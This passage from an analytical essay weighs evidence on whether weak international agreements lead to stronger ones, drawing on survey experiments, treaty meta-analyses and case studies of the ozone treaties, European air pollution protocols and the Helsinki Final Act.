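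Unlike players in these games, who decide only for themselves, governments also respond to voters, campaigners and officials. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran separate experiments with voters, activists and government officials on how they react when companies voluntarily limit environmental damage. In all three groups, fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced the desire for strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

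The result for activists is the most worrying for defenders of weak agreements, who often rely on campaigners to demand the next step. The effect of full participation is also worrying for norm-builders, who want many countries to join a weak agreement, because wide participation may convince people that the problem is under control. These results may not apply to treaties, since they concern a voluntary company programme and people may trust governments more or less than companies.

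Weaker demand for regulation is not always bad. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) notes that self-regulation can sometimes be cheaper to organise than law. That helps only if companies really change what they do, and even then the benefit may be smaller than that of a law.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities found a similar effect with two government policies. The strong one was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild one would automatically enrol households in renewable electricity plans but let them opt out. In six experiments published in 2019, the researchers asked people to imagine being policymakers. Some could adopt only the tax, while others could also adopt automatic enrolment. In later experiments, everyone considered both policies but in different orders.

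| Participants compared | Support for tax when offered alone or first | Support for tax when default was also available or came first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 online volunteers | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online volunteers | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online volunteers, with the tax's costs emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online volunteers, with the costs emphasised | 45% | 26% |
| 409 online volunteers | 61% | 43% |
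| 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 379 online volunteers | 70% | 60% |

Some of these differences could be due to chance on their own, but they are all in the same direction, and the effect is clear when the researchers combine the studies. In the fifth comparison, the effect was large enough to turn a majority for the tax into a minority. It also appeared among policy school graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced public policy, directly or indirectly.

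To check whether people were simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once, the researchers paired the carbon tax with automatic enrolment in a pension plan, and support for the tax stayed at 44 percent. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the green default either. Because only the mild policy weakened support for the other, advocates of a strong agreement may do better to present it before anyone proposes a weaker alternative.

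Two small changes removed the effect. When the researchers explained that the green default would have little impact on total emissions, 72 percent supported the tax even after considering the default. When they instead said the revenue could fund cuts to other taxes, 73 percent supported it. Neither change significantly reduced support for the default. On average, participants had thought the default was at least roughly as effective as the tax. But some who knew the tax was more effective were also less willing to adopt it when the default was available, so ignorance was only part of the explanation.

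This supports part of Gardiner's case, because the harm seems to depend on people thinking that a small measure will do a lot. It also suggests that a government adopting a weak measure can avoid this harm by being honest about how weak it is. Politicians rarely describe their own agreements that way, so campaigners or independent experts might have to.

These surveys measured what people said they would do in an imaginary situation, a few minutes after they read about it. The effect could fade within a week, or grow as opponents of the tax repeated that the green default was enough. The researchers also did not present the default as a first step toward a tax. Many weak treaties include an explicit promise of stronger measures later, which might keep up demand for those measures or reassure people even more.

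### Trust and pressure

In the games, people cooperated more when they had some protection against being exploited. The gradual schedule limited how much they could lose while they learned about each other, and the binding minimum ensured that everyone gave something. Reviews and recommended minimums protected them much less. Weak agreements are therefore more likely to build trust if governments can take small risks and quickly see whether others have done the same.

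The surveys instead measured whether people outside a negotiation still want more. A weak agreement could easily increase trust between governments while reducing public pressure on them. Suppose a strong treaty requires both that governments trust each other to keep it and that their voters demand it. If the chance of trust is 40 percent, the chance of voter demand is 60 percent, and the two are independent, the chance of a treaty is 24 percent. If a weak agreement raises the chance of trust to 60 percent and lowers the chance of voter demand to 45 percent, the chance of a treaty rises to 27 percent. If the chance of voter demand drops to 35 percent instead, the chance of a treaty falls to 21 percent.

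Which effect matters more depends on what is preventing a strong agreement. If two rival governments both want to limit a weapon but fear that the other will cheat, they have a lot to gain from a small, well-monitored agreement, even if it makes their voters less worried. If governments trust each other reasonably well but do not want to pay for deep cuts, public pressure would help more, so a weak agreement that reassures voters could do real damage. Experimenters could measure both effects together in a cooperation game where voters can replace the players after each round.

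## Statistical studies of many treaties

Treaty records are hard to interpret, even though there are more than 250,000 treaties to study. Governments decide for themselves whether to begin with an easy first step, rather than being assigned one as they would be in a laboratory experiment.

Suppose 40 countries of equal size consider joining a treaty that will have no effect. Half of them already plan to cut their emissions by 10 percent, and the other half expect a 10 percent rise. If 16 of the countries planning cuts join, but only 4 of those expecting a rise, members' emissions fall by 6 percent on average and other countries' emissions rise by 6 percent. A simple comparison of the two groups would wrongly attribute a 12-percentage-point cut to the treaty.

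Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, in *Intergovernmental Institutions* (2020), explain that the interests that lead a government to accept an obligation also lead it to behave as the obligation requires. They recommend comparing members with an estimate of what similar governments would have done without the agreement, then tracing how the agreement led to the difference. If a treaty attracts only countries that already planned to make cuts, and doesn't change what they do, comparing them with nonmembers that had similar plans would correctly show no effect. But researchers can't observe a government's private plans, so they use substitutes such as its wealth or whether it is a democracy.

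Governments also choose what to put in their treaties. If treaties with penalties work better, the penalties may be the reason, or governments may have agreed to penalties only where they all already meant to comply.

### Whether treaties change what governments do

The broadest evidence comes from a review that Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. About 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments intended, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

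The researchers compared treaties outside trade and finance by whether they provided for complaints, oversight, transparency or enforcement (penalties such as fines or expulsion). Of these, only enforcement was associated with better results. The protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* set out this comparison in advance, so the researchers did not choose it because of its results. Treaties negotiated in small forums also did better.

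The researchers converted every result to a Z-statistic so that they could combine studies of subjects as different as tariffs and child labour. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). It shows how confident we can be that an effect exists, but not how large the effect is. A treaty that cut pollution by 1 percent can score higher than one that cut it by 20 percent if there is much more data on the first treaty. The review also can't remove self-selection from the studies it combines, and nobody assigned enforcement to treaties at random.

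Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies measuring treaties' effects from ratification found much smaller effects than those measuring from signature, and that studies measuring from entry into force found none. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, suggested in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the negotiations, with their meetings and publicity, may matter more than the resulting law. That would support the case for weak agreements, since governments can negotiate without accepting strict duties. But the same pattern would appear if governments tend to sign treaties when they are already changing their policies.

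Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the considerable effort. This goes further than their evidence, because the studies measured whether each treaty achieved its own aims, not whether it made the next treaty easier to reach. By that measure, a framework convention that changed nothing for ten years and then led to a strong protocol would count as a failure.

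### Members compared with similar outsiders

*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* deals with self-selection more directly. It first examines which countries accept firm emissions limits, and finds that they are mostly rich democracies. It then compares treaty members with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries that closely matches the members' emissions in the years before a treaty. Any gap between the two after the treaty takes effect is an estimate of what the treaty achieved.

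Nearly every country made a pledge under the Paris Agreement, so there were hardly any countries without one to serve as a comparison group. The study instead compared countries with firm, unconditional pledges covering nearly all greenhouse gases with countries whose pledges were looser. It also covered the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the ozone treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), industrial chemicals that warm the climate. For that agreement, it compared developed countries, which had the strictest schedule, with the rest.

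The table gives the estimates after adjusting for wealth and democracy. The ranges are approximate 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Agreement | Countries with firm limits | Years covered | Estimated effect, as % of 1990 emissions | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | 34 | 2005–2012 | +1 | −16 to +18 |
| Paris | 40 | 2016–2022 | −1 | −8 to +5 |
| Kigali (HFCs only) | 40 | 2019–2022 | −12 | −18 to −5 |

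Kyoto appeared to have cut members' emissions by 25 percent of their 1990 level, but the whole effect disappeared once the author adjusted for wealth and democracy. This shows how badly self-selection can distort such estimates.

The ranges don't support the author's definite conclusion that neither Kyoto nor Paris lowered emissions. Kyoto's limits averaged only about 3 percent below 1990 levels, so the treaty could have achieved much of what its members hoped and the effect would still have been too small to detect. Earlier studies of Kyoto with similar methods had mixed results. The Paris estimate is more precise, but it would miss any effect the agreement had equally on all countries, whatever they pledged.

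The author attributes Kigali's success to penalties. Under Kyoto and Paris, the main threat to a country that cheats is that others will abandon their commitments too, which harms everyone. Under Kigali, members can restrict trade with the offender and withhold money from it. This explanation is plausible and agrees with Hoffman's finding on enforcement, but HFCs are a small part of total emissions and may simply be easier to cut. Kigali also fits poorly with the case against weak agreements, because it belongs to a series that began with an ozone convention with no binding limits.

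### Human rights promises

Human rights treaties are useful for studying indirect effects, because most have little enforcement and campaigners use them often. Their direct results are poor. In Hoffman's review, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty, including worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking their promises. But almost every country has joined the convention, so researchers have very few non-members to compare with members.

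In *The Paradox of Empty Promises* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui separated the direct and indirect effects of human rights treaties, using data on government repression from 1976 to 1999. Ratification often came with no improvement in how governments treated people, and sometimes with worse treatment. Countries with stronger links to international civil society treated people better. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argued that treaties can help indirectly by making human rights a legitimate standard to which activists can hold governments.

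This is the norm-builders' argument. If a treaty gives activists a standard to use everywhere, it may also help people in countries that never joined, which could explain why it looks useless when researchers compare countries that ratified it with those that did not. But links to civil society, like treaty membership, are not random, because a government that lets its citizens join international organisations is probably less repressive to begin with.

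### Depth, penalties and membership

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reported a correlation of 0.74 (the maximum is 1) between the depth of environmental agreements and the strength of their enforcement. The sample was the 50 agreements on a United Nations list that were in force and that the United States had signed. Of these, 35 had no enforcement or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, and 5 were too vague to classify. Only 10 specified penalties or a procedure for imposing them.

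The result fits the argument that deep agreements need stronger penalties, but it is weaker evidence than the number alone makes it seem. For this study, Downs and his co-workers measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since signing, not by what the agreement required, and Downs himself called the measure crude. If two treaties both require a 30 percent cut, and the one with penalties achieves 30 percent while the other achieves 10, the first is three times as deep on this measure. The correlation could therefore mean that governments attach penalties to demanding treaties, that penalties make treaties work, or that governments accept penalties when they already expect to comply.

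*Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) used data on more than 200 environmental treaties open to all countries to test how a treaty's features affected the number of countries that ratified it. Specific obligations reduced participation. Monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect, so this finding does not support leaving enforcement out of a first agreement to attract more countries. Offers of financial or technical help increased participation substantially, and procedures for settling disputes also increased it.

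Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments don't necessarily have to water down a treaty to attract members. Their finding about assistance is the most useful, because negotiators can offer a reluctant country assistance instead of weaker terms. Their finding about enforcement is less reassuring, because negotiators usually know which penalties would drive important countries away and leave them out. The data therefore mostly cover penalties that governments were willing to accept. The researchers acknowledge that the hardest problems may never reach a treaty.

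The study's measure of depth also includes specific obligations and enforcement, but a treaty can have both and still be shallow. The study is therefore better evidence about how to word a treaty than about how much to ask for.

### Whether weak treaties grow stronger

Downs also used the 50 agreements to compare two ways of starting an agreement. Fourteen followed the advice of scholars who expect governments to become more cooperative by taking part. These agreements included nearly every relevant country, began with soft commitments, required near-unanimity for decisions and avoided coercion. Another seven began with fewer countries and much stronger enforcement, then admitted more countries over time.

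The typical small, strict agreement achieved 53 percent more depth than the typical inclusive one, and the difference remained significant after Downs accounted for the number of members. Nearly a third of the inclusive agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The strict agreements grew by an average of 308 percent, which would take a group of five countries to about twenty. So strict rules did not keep later members away, at least in these cases.

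This comparison directly challenges the stepping-stone argument, but seven agreements is a small sample. Countries that can agree on penalties at the beginning are probably keener to cooperate or face an easier problem. Downs also warned that a small group is little use when the agreement depends on the countries that refuse to join. The comparison also doesn't show what the reluctant members of the fourteen inclusive agreements would have done without those agreements.

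Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, tracked 371 binding environmental agreements that governments had signed between 1945 and 2015, each with at least three members, and recorded every later protocol and amendment. By the end of 2015, 62 percent had never changed. About 23 percent had gained at least one protocol, and the original text of 20 percent had been amended at least once.

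The 23 percent figure is not the success rate of framework conventions, because most of the treaties were not frameworks. Only 21 percent mentioned later instruments such as protocols or annexes. Some of the unchanged treaties may have needed no change. Others developed through decisions at members' meetings, which the researchers did not count. The Inter-American Convention for the Protection and Conservation of Sea Turtles, for example, has had no amendments since governments signed it in 1996, but its members have adopted many resolutions.

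Laurens and colleagues used event history analysis to find out what makes change more likely. This method estimates how the rate of change at any given time depends on a treaty's features. It can include recent treaties without counting them as failures. For example, a treaty signed in 2013 with no protocol by the end of 2015 counts as two years or so without one.

Deeper treaties changed more often overall, but depth made no difference to how quickly a treaty gained protocols. The protocol result is the closest the data come to testing whether weak treaties get stronger, and it gives little support to either side. Shallow treaties should have gained protocols faster than deep ones if governments mostly used them as first steps, and more slowly if shallowness usually prevented further agreement.

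The measure of depth was rough because it counted how many of eight kinds of activity a treaty restricted, such as trade, production or emissions, but ignored how tight the restrictions were. The sample also contained only existing treaties, so the data can't show whether a problem covered by a weak treaty gets a strong one sooner than a similar problem with no treaty.

Treaties that set up regular meetings of governments gained protocols at about 3.4 times the rate of those that did not. This supports DeSombre's view that institutions help governments take the next step, though governments that already expect to negotiate protocols have a good reason to schedule meetings. Committees of scientists and other outsiders, and rules on public participation, made no clear difference to protocols. This gives less support to the part of DeSombre's argument that relied on science, although the researchers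 could not count outside bodies such as the UN climate panel.

Treaties also changed more often when many of the original signatories failed to ratify them. For every additional 10 percentage points of signatories that failed to ratify, the rate of new protocols was more than 50 percent higher. Laurens and colleagues think members take this as a sign that a treaty is unsatisfactory and revise it to win over the missing countries. Members might offer money, as those of the ozone treaty did in 1990 after China and India had refused to ratify, or they might weaken the rules. The researchers counted changes without judging whether they made a treaty stronger, so a high rate of change would not show that treaties were getting stronger.

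New members can also change a treaty. Ten countries signed the whaling convention in 1946, mainly to keep whale hunting sustainable. Any country could join, and a three-quarters majority could change the quotas. By 1982 there were 37 members, many with no whaling industry, and they voted to set commercial quotas to zero over the objections of most whaling countries. This is nearly the reverse of the strategy Downs favoured, since the founders were reluctant and the newcomers wanted stricter rules. The newcomers could tighten the rules because the founders had given up their veto. Governments are much less likely to do that when they expect outsiders to vote for something costly.

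## Weak agreements that were followed by strong ones

Averages over hundreds of treaties can't show how one agreement led to another, so it helps to look closely at three cases: the ozone treaties, the European agreements on air pollution, and the Helsinki Final Act on security and human rights. Each began with a text that set no binding limits, and much stronger commitments followed. Because all three are successes, they can show how a weak agreement might help but can't be used to estimate how often one does.

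### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, and within a few years American consumers had cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. According to Jehn (2026), the United States, Canada, Finland, Norway and Sweden all regulated CFCs at home before any global agreement, mainly because their own citizens pressed for it.

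On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework convention that obliged them to take "appropriate measures", cooperate on research and exchange information. It set no limit on any chemical, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that this disappointed many people. Negotiators had also been drafting a protocol on CFCs but had not finished it. In resolutions printed with the treaty in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), governments asked for that work to continue and authorised a conference to adopt the protocol, "if possible in 1987".

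Governments met that date by adopting the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirty months after the Vienna Convention, and then strengthened it repeatedly. The table shows what each step required of developed countries. Most of the dates come from the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*.

| Step | Main requirements for developed countries |
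|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | No limits |
| Montreal, 1987 | CFCs 20% below the 1986 level by 1994 and 50% below by 1998–99; halons (used in fire extinguishers) frozen at the 1986 level |
| London, 1990 | CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride cut by 100% by 2000; methyl chloroform by 100% by 2005 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons cut by 100% by 1994; CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 100% by 1996; HCFCs (milder substitutes) to be phased out from 2004; methyl bromide frozen at the 1991 level |
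| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide cut by 100% by 2005 |
| Beijing, 1999 | Tighter controls on making and trading HCFCs |
| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs cut by 85% by 2036 |

Developing countries had later deadlines. Under the London terms, they had until 2010 to give up CFCs, and under Kigali most of them have until 2045 to cut HFCs by 80 percent.

*The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) argues that governments reached a stronger agreement, and reached it earlier, by starting with a convention than they would have by waiting until they were ready for serious cuts. In 1985, or even in 1987, no one could have negotiated everything in the later amendments. DeSombre later defended small first steps against Gardiner.

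That last point is surely right, but it applies to the Montreal Protocol and what came after. The case that the Vienna Convention helped is weaker. The convention did not take effect until September 1988, a year after governments had adopted the protocol. When they adopted it, the convention's conference of members had never met, and no government had filed a report under the convention. The habit of working together inside a functioning institution therefore cannot explain how Vienna led to Montreal.

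The Vienna Convention set a mandate and a deadline for the protocol, which may have kept the negotiations from drifting. But the group drafting the protocol had started work before the convention, and governments could have told it to continue without signing one. There is also little sign that the convention delayed anything. The protocol followed thirty months later, which is very fast for a treaty of this kind, and the governments that wanted controls kept asking for them in the meantime.

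Much else changed in those thirty months. In May 1985, two months after the conference, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. IISD credits the discovery with spurring governments to agree to the Montreal Protocol, whereas DeSombre stresses that the problem was still theoretical when they negotiated. Both can be true, because the hole raised alarm before scientists had established its cause.

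#### Cheap substitutes and self-interest

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains the Montreal Protocol mainly by what the United States stood to gain. The table gives official American projections, in billions of 1985 dollars, which Sunstein takes from Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft*.

| | Montreal Protocol | United States makes the same cuts alone |
|---|---|---|
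| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |

Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer. The regulators projected more than five million American deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. Such long-range projections are open to doubt, but the United States would have gained by acting alone even if the benefits were a tenth as large. President Reagan's economic advisers reached a similar conclusion, which settled a dispute between the environmental regulators and a sceptical budget office.

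American industry had also changed its position, starting in 1986, apparently because it had made progress on safe substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, was well placed to sell them, and companies that expected strict rules at home wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. DeSombre agrees with much of this and traces the search for substitutes to the early American restrictions. If so, the pressure on companies came from national law rather than from the Vienna Convention, which set no rules for them to follow.

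Self-interest explains the American position better than the European one. People in Britain, France and Italy were also at risk of skin cancer, but their governments urged caution, and Britain was worried about its own producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. The Americans proposed a 95 percent cut, the Europeans suggested a freeze, and they compromised on a 50 percent cut. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson gives most weight to a small group of American officials who took "an extreme negotiating position" and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN's environment programme, also pushed the talks forward before scientists had resolved the main uncertainties, and Mitchell and colleagues treat this as a clear case of individual leadership making a difference.

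The Montreal Protocol was perhaps not very deep at the start for the United States, which had good reason to make the cuts anyway, but it was much deeper for countries that had wanted only a freeze. The difference between the two columns of the American projections, about $2.2 trillion, is a rough estimate of what other countries' cuts were worth to Americans. Some economists thought that governments would have done the same without the protocol. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the protocol had a real effect.

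The 1987 Montreal Protocol was inadequate, since halving CFC use would not have stopped the damage to the ozone layer. This is probably why people remember it as a modest beginning, but halving the use of a profitable chemical within about twelve years was a substantial commitment. The ozone case is therefore weak support for beginning with an agreement that changes nothing.

#### Penalties, payments and votes

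The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. India was planning to expand its CFC production and at first refused to join. It signed in 1992, after its potential export markets had shrunk and members had promised to help pay for the switch away from CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Duncan Brack concluded in his study of the trade rules, published by Routledge, that they contributed significantly to attracting members and limiting the damage.

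We can't tell how much of India's decision was due to the threat and how much to the money. The two were probably stronger together, because a penalty alone would have seemed unfair to poor countries that had done little to cause the problem, and money alone would have left them free to hold out for more. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty must attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, all at once. It is easy to write a treaty that does only one or two of these. Vienna, for example, attracted members by requiring almost nothing.

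The fund for poorer countries is a better example of one step leading to another. In 1987 governments gave developing countries a ten-year delay but left funding vague. According to the Multilateral Fund's own history, the members promised aid at their first meeting in 1989 and set up the fund in London the next year. It began with $240 million. Its committee was stricter than the agencies spending the money had expected, and at its third meeting rejected all of their work programmes as confusing and overlapping.

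The strongest evidence for the view that weak agreements lead to stronger ones is the Montreal Protocol's procedure for adjusting limits. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But two thirds of the members can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical already covered, provided they include majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds all members six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. Panels of scientists and engineers report to the members on how much damage is occurring and which substitutes work. After 1987 the damage proved worse than expected, and in under three years the members went from agreeing to cut CFCs by 50 percent to agreeing to phase them out completely. In 1992 they brought the phase-out date forward by four years.

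New science and cheaper substitutes would have created pressure for stricter limits under any treaty. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure saved time by letting governments respond without a new round of ratifications. This procedure was part of the Protocol, not the earlier Vienna Convention. Governments agreed that they could be outvoted on further cuts in a treaty that already committed them to a large one.

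Later steps were slower. Companies had partly replaced CFCs with HFCs, so the treaty's success had helped create a new climate problem. Governments needed nearly ten years of talks to agree on limits on HFCs in Kigali. By the time they returned there in November 2026, they had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. At that meeting, they agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029. They made less progress on HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas. Scientists measure more of it in the air than countries' reports can explain, but the members agreed only to encourage voluntary data sharing and ask for more analysis.

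### Air pollution in Europe

In the 1960s scientists began to link dying lakes in Scandinavia to sulphur from power stations and factories elsewhere in Europe. Several of the governments responsible doubted the link until studies between 1972 and 1977 confirmed it. In November 1979 European and North American governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva. They promised to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and, "as far as possible", to reduce it gradually.

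The convention also backed EMEP, a shared monitoring programme that was already running. EMEP collects emissions figures, measures pollution in air and rain, and models where the wind carries it. In 1984 governments agreed on a protocol to fund EMEP through compulsory contributions, before they had agreed on any emissions cuts.

The first binding limits came in July 1985, five years and eight months after the convention. Each country that joined the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur had to cut its emissions to at least 30 percent below the 1980 level by 1993. Britain, Poland, Ireland and Greece did not sign it, but they stayed in the convention and later signed the second sulphur protocol. The Helsinki Protocol resembles the small, strict start that Downs favoured, except that its members were already part of a larger, weaker agreement.

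The later protocols did not become steadily stricter. The 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides only required countries to return emissions to their 1987 level by the end of 1994. The 1991 protocol on volatile organic compounds, which help form smog, let each country choose among three targets, one of which was a freeze.

The second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, replaced the uniform percentage cut with a separate emissions ceiling for each country for 2000, 2005 and 2010. Governments based the ceilings on how much acid different ecosystems could tolerate and where cuts would protect them most cheaply. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 used similar reasoning for four pollutants at once.

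A hypothetical example shows why this could help. Countries A and B each emit 100 tonnes of sulphur. The wind carries 40 percent of A's sulphur to a region of sensitive lakes, but only 5 percent of B's. If both countries cut their emissions by 30 percent, they emit 60 tonnes less in total, and 13.5 tonnes less reaches the lakes. A could achieve the same reduction at the lakes alone by cutting about 34 tonnes. Negotiators can work this out only if they know where each country's sulphur lands, and A will agree to the larger share only if it trusts the figures.

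Here an early, undemanding step clearly supplied years of shared measurements, without which governments could not have written the Oslo ceilings. IVL, the Swedish environmental research institute, adds in a review that regular contact between scientists and policymakers built trust and legitimacy. Scientists who took part have some incentive to believe this, but the ceilings do rest on their models. But the monitoring began before the convention, so governments might have financed it without one.

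The convention's role in the first sulphur protocol is less clear. West Germany resisted controls in 1979 but changed sides in 1982, after reports that its forests were dying. This removed the largest obstacle to controls within western continental Europe. The convention gave West Germany and the Scandinavian countries a forum for pressing other governments, but it did not cause the forest damage that seems to have changed West Germany's position.

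#### Whether the protocols lowered emissions

European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80 percent since the 1990s, according to Syke, the Finnish environment institute. Economists have disagreed for twenty years about how much of the earlier decline was due to the protocols. Some early studies found that the 1985 protocol had worked. Other economists objected that these studies had ignored self-selection, the possibility that the countries that signed were those already more likely to cut emissions.

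In two versions of *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, the economists Arild Aakvik and Sigve Tjøtta reached different answers. Both versions used data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002 and compared changes in emissions in countries that had joined a protocol with changes in those that had not. In the 2007 draft, they estimated that the 1985 protocol reduced emissions by about 3 percent a year and the Oslo protocol by about 4 percent. In the version published in 2011, they found no significant effect of either protocol, this time allowing each country's emissions to follow its own curved path over time.

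Such a curve can hide a real effect. If a country's emissions are flat until it joins a protocol and then fall steadily, a curve fitted to the whole period will bend downward even if the protocol caused the fall, and the economist will attribute much of the fall to the country's own path. But the curve is useful if the fall had another cause, as in France, which opened many nuclear power stations in the 1980s and burned less oil and coal.

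Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, tried to avoid the problem by comparing each member with a synthetic control built from countries with similar earlier emissions. The study covered the world from 1970 to 2008, except Germany and the countries most affected by the collapse of the Soviet Union.

| Study | Agreement | Estimated effect on members' emissions |
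|---|---|---|
| Aakvik and Tjøtta, draft | Sulphur, 1985 | About −3% a year |
| Aakvik and Tjøtta, draft | Sulphur, 1994 | About −4% a year |
| Aakvik and Tjøtta, published | Sulphur, 1985 and 1994 | Not significant |
| Isaksen, counting from 1980 | Sulphur, 1985 | −23% after five years, −22% after ten |
| Isaksen, counting from 1987 | Sulphur, 1985 | Small and not significant |
| Isaksen, counting from 1987 | Nitrogen oxides, 1988 | −11% after five years, −18% after ten |
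| Isaksen | Volatile organic compounds, 1991 | −15% after five years, −20% after ten |

Isaksen counts both sulphur estimates from 1980 because the protocol's cuts were measured against that year. Isaksen reasons that governments began to act once they had signed the convention and expected limits to follow. But the whole gap opened between 1980 and 1985, before anyone had signed the protocol, and it did not grow afterwards.

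If the gap is a real effect, the vague convention of 1979 and the talks that followed it caused the cuts, and the binding protocol only recorded what governments had already done. This would strongly support weak first agreements. But Isaksen acknowledges in a note that countries whose emissions were falling for other reasons may have been more willing to ratify. Matching countries on what they did before 1980 can't rule this out, because France, for instance, planned its nuclear stations in the 1970s but opened most of them later.

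The results for the other two pollutants are easier to believe, since the counting starts close to the date of each agreement and the gap between members and similar countries keeps growing. Members also cut nitrogen oxides by more than similar countries did, even though the protocol required only a freeze. This suggests that a protocol that looks undemanding can still lead members to cut emissions somewhat more than they otherwise would have.

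An agreement can be more sophisticated without being deeper. In a 2003 study, Finus and Tjøtta calculated how far each country would have cut its sulphur emissions if it had considered only its own interests. The Oslo ceilings were very close to those levels. By this estimate, the agreement required little more than countries would have done in their own interests, although it was unusually well designed and drew on fifteen years of science.

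An amended Gothenburg Protocol took effect in 2019, and governments are now revising it again. They aim to halve air pollution's harm to health and ecosystems between 2015 and 2040. In *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*, AirClim expects no agreement before the end of 2027 and thinks the European Union's new commitments may go only modestly beyond its existing law.

### The Helsinki Final Act

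On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 countries signed the Helsinki Final Act. They included the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European communist state except Albania. The Soviet government mainly wanted the West to accept the borders drawn after the Second World War. In return, western European negotiators obtained provisions on family visits, travel and access to information, and a promise to respect human rights, including freedom of thought and religion. The signatories specified that the document was not a treaty.

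The governments that signed the Helsinki Final Act did promise to publish it, and Soviet newspapers printed the full text. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to record violations and report them to those governments. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents published Charter 77, which listed rights that their government had accepted but was denying them. The US Congress set up a commission to collect such reports, and western diplomats raised individual cases at the follow-up meetings scheduled in the Final Act.

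The authorities jailed many of these people. Orlov was sentenced to seven years in a labour camp, and by September 1982 so few members of the Moscow group were free that it disbanded. The first follow-up meeting, in Belgrade, ended in 1978 with a statement that did not mention human rights. An observer at that time could reasonably have called the Final Act a failure.

Stronger commitments came more than a decade after the Helsinki Final Act was signed in 1975. In Vienna in January 1989, governments agreed that any of them could demand information from another about a human rights case. In Copenhagen in 1990, they promised free elections and the rule of law. In Moscow in 1991, they accepted that human rights in one country were a legitimate concern of all the others, and agreed to allow some expert missions without the consent of the country concerned. None of these commitments was legally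 binding. Binding limits came from an older agreement, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which has its own court. Czechoslovakia and Hungary joined it in 1992, and Poland in 1993.

The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Final Act contributed to the end of communist rule. In his account, as norm-builders would expect, governments that had publicly accepted human rights found it harder to crush people who asked them to keep their word, because repression now damaged their standing and their cooperation with the West. Opposition groups also gained allies abroad and a shared vocabulary at home.

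Good evidence supports the early part of this chain. The groups named themselves after the agreement, quoted it and sent their reports to its signatories. But Charter 77 also cited two binding United Nations human rights treaties, which had come into force in Czechoslovakia in 1976, and Soviet dissidents had been organising around human rights since at least 1969. Without Helsinki, the groups would still have had something to quote, though probably a smaller audience and no scheduled meetings where other governments would raise their cases.

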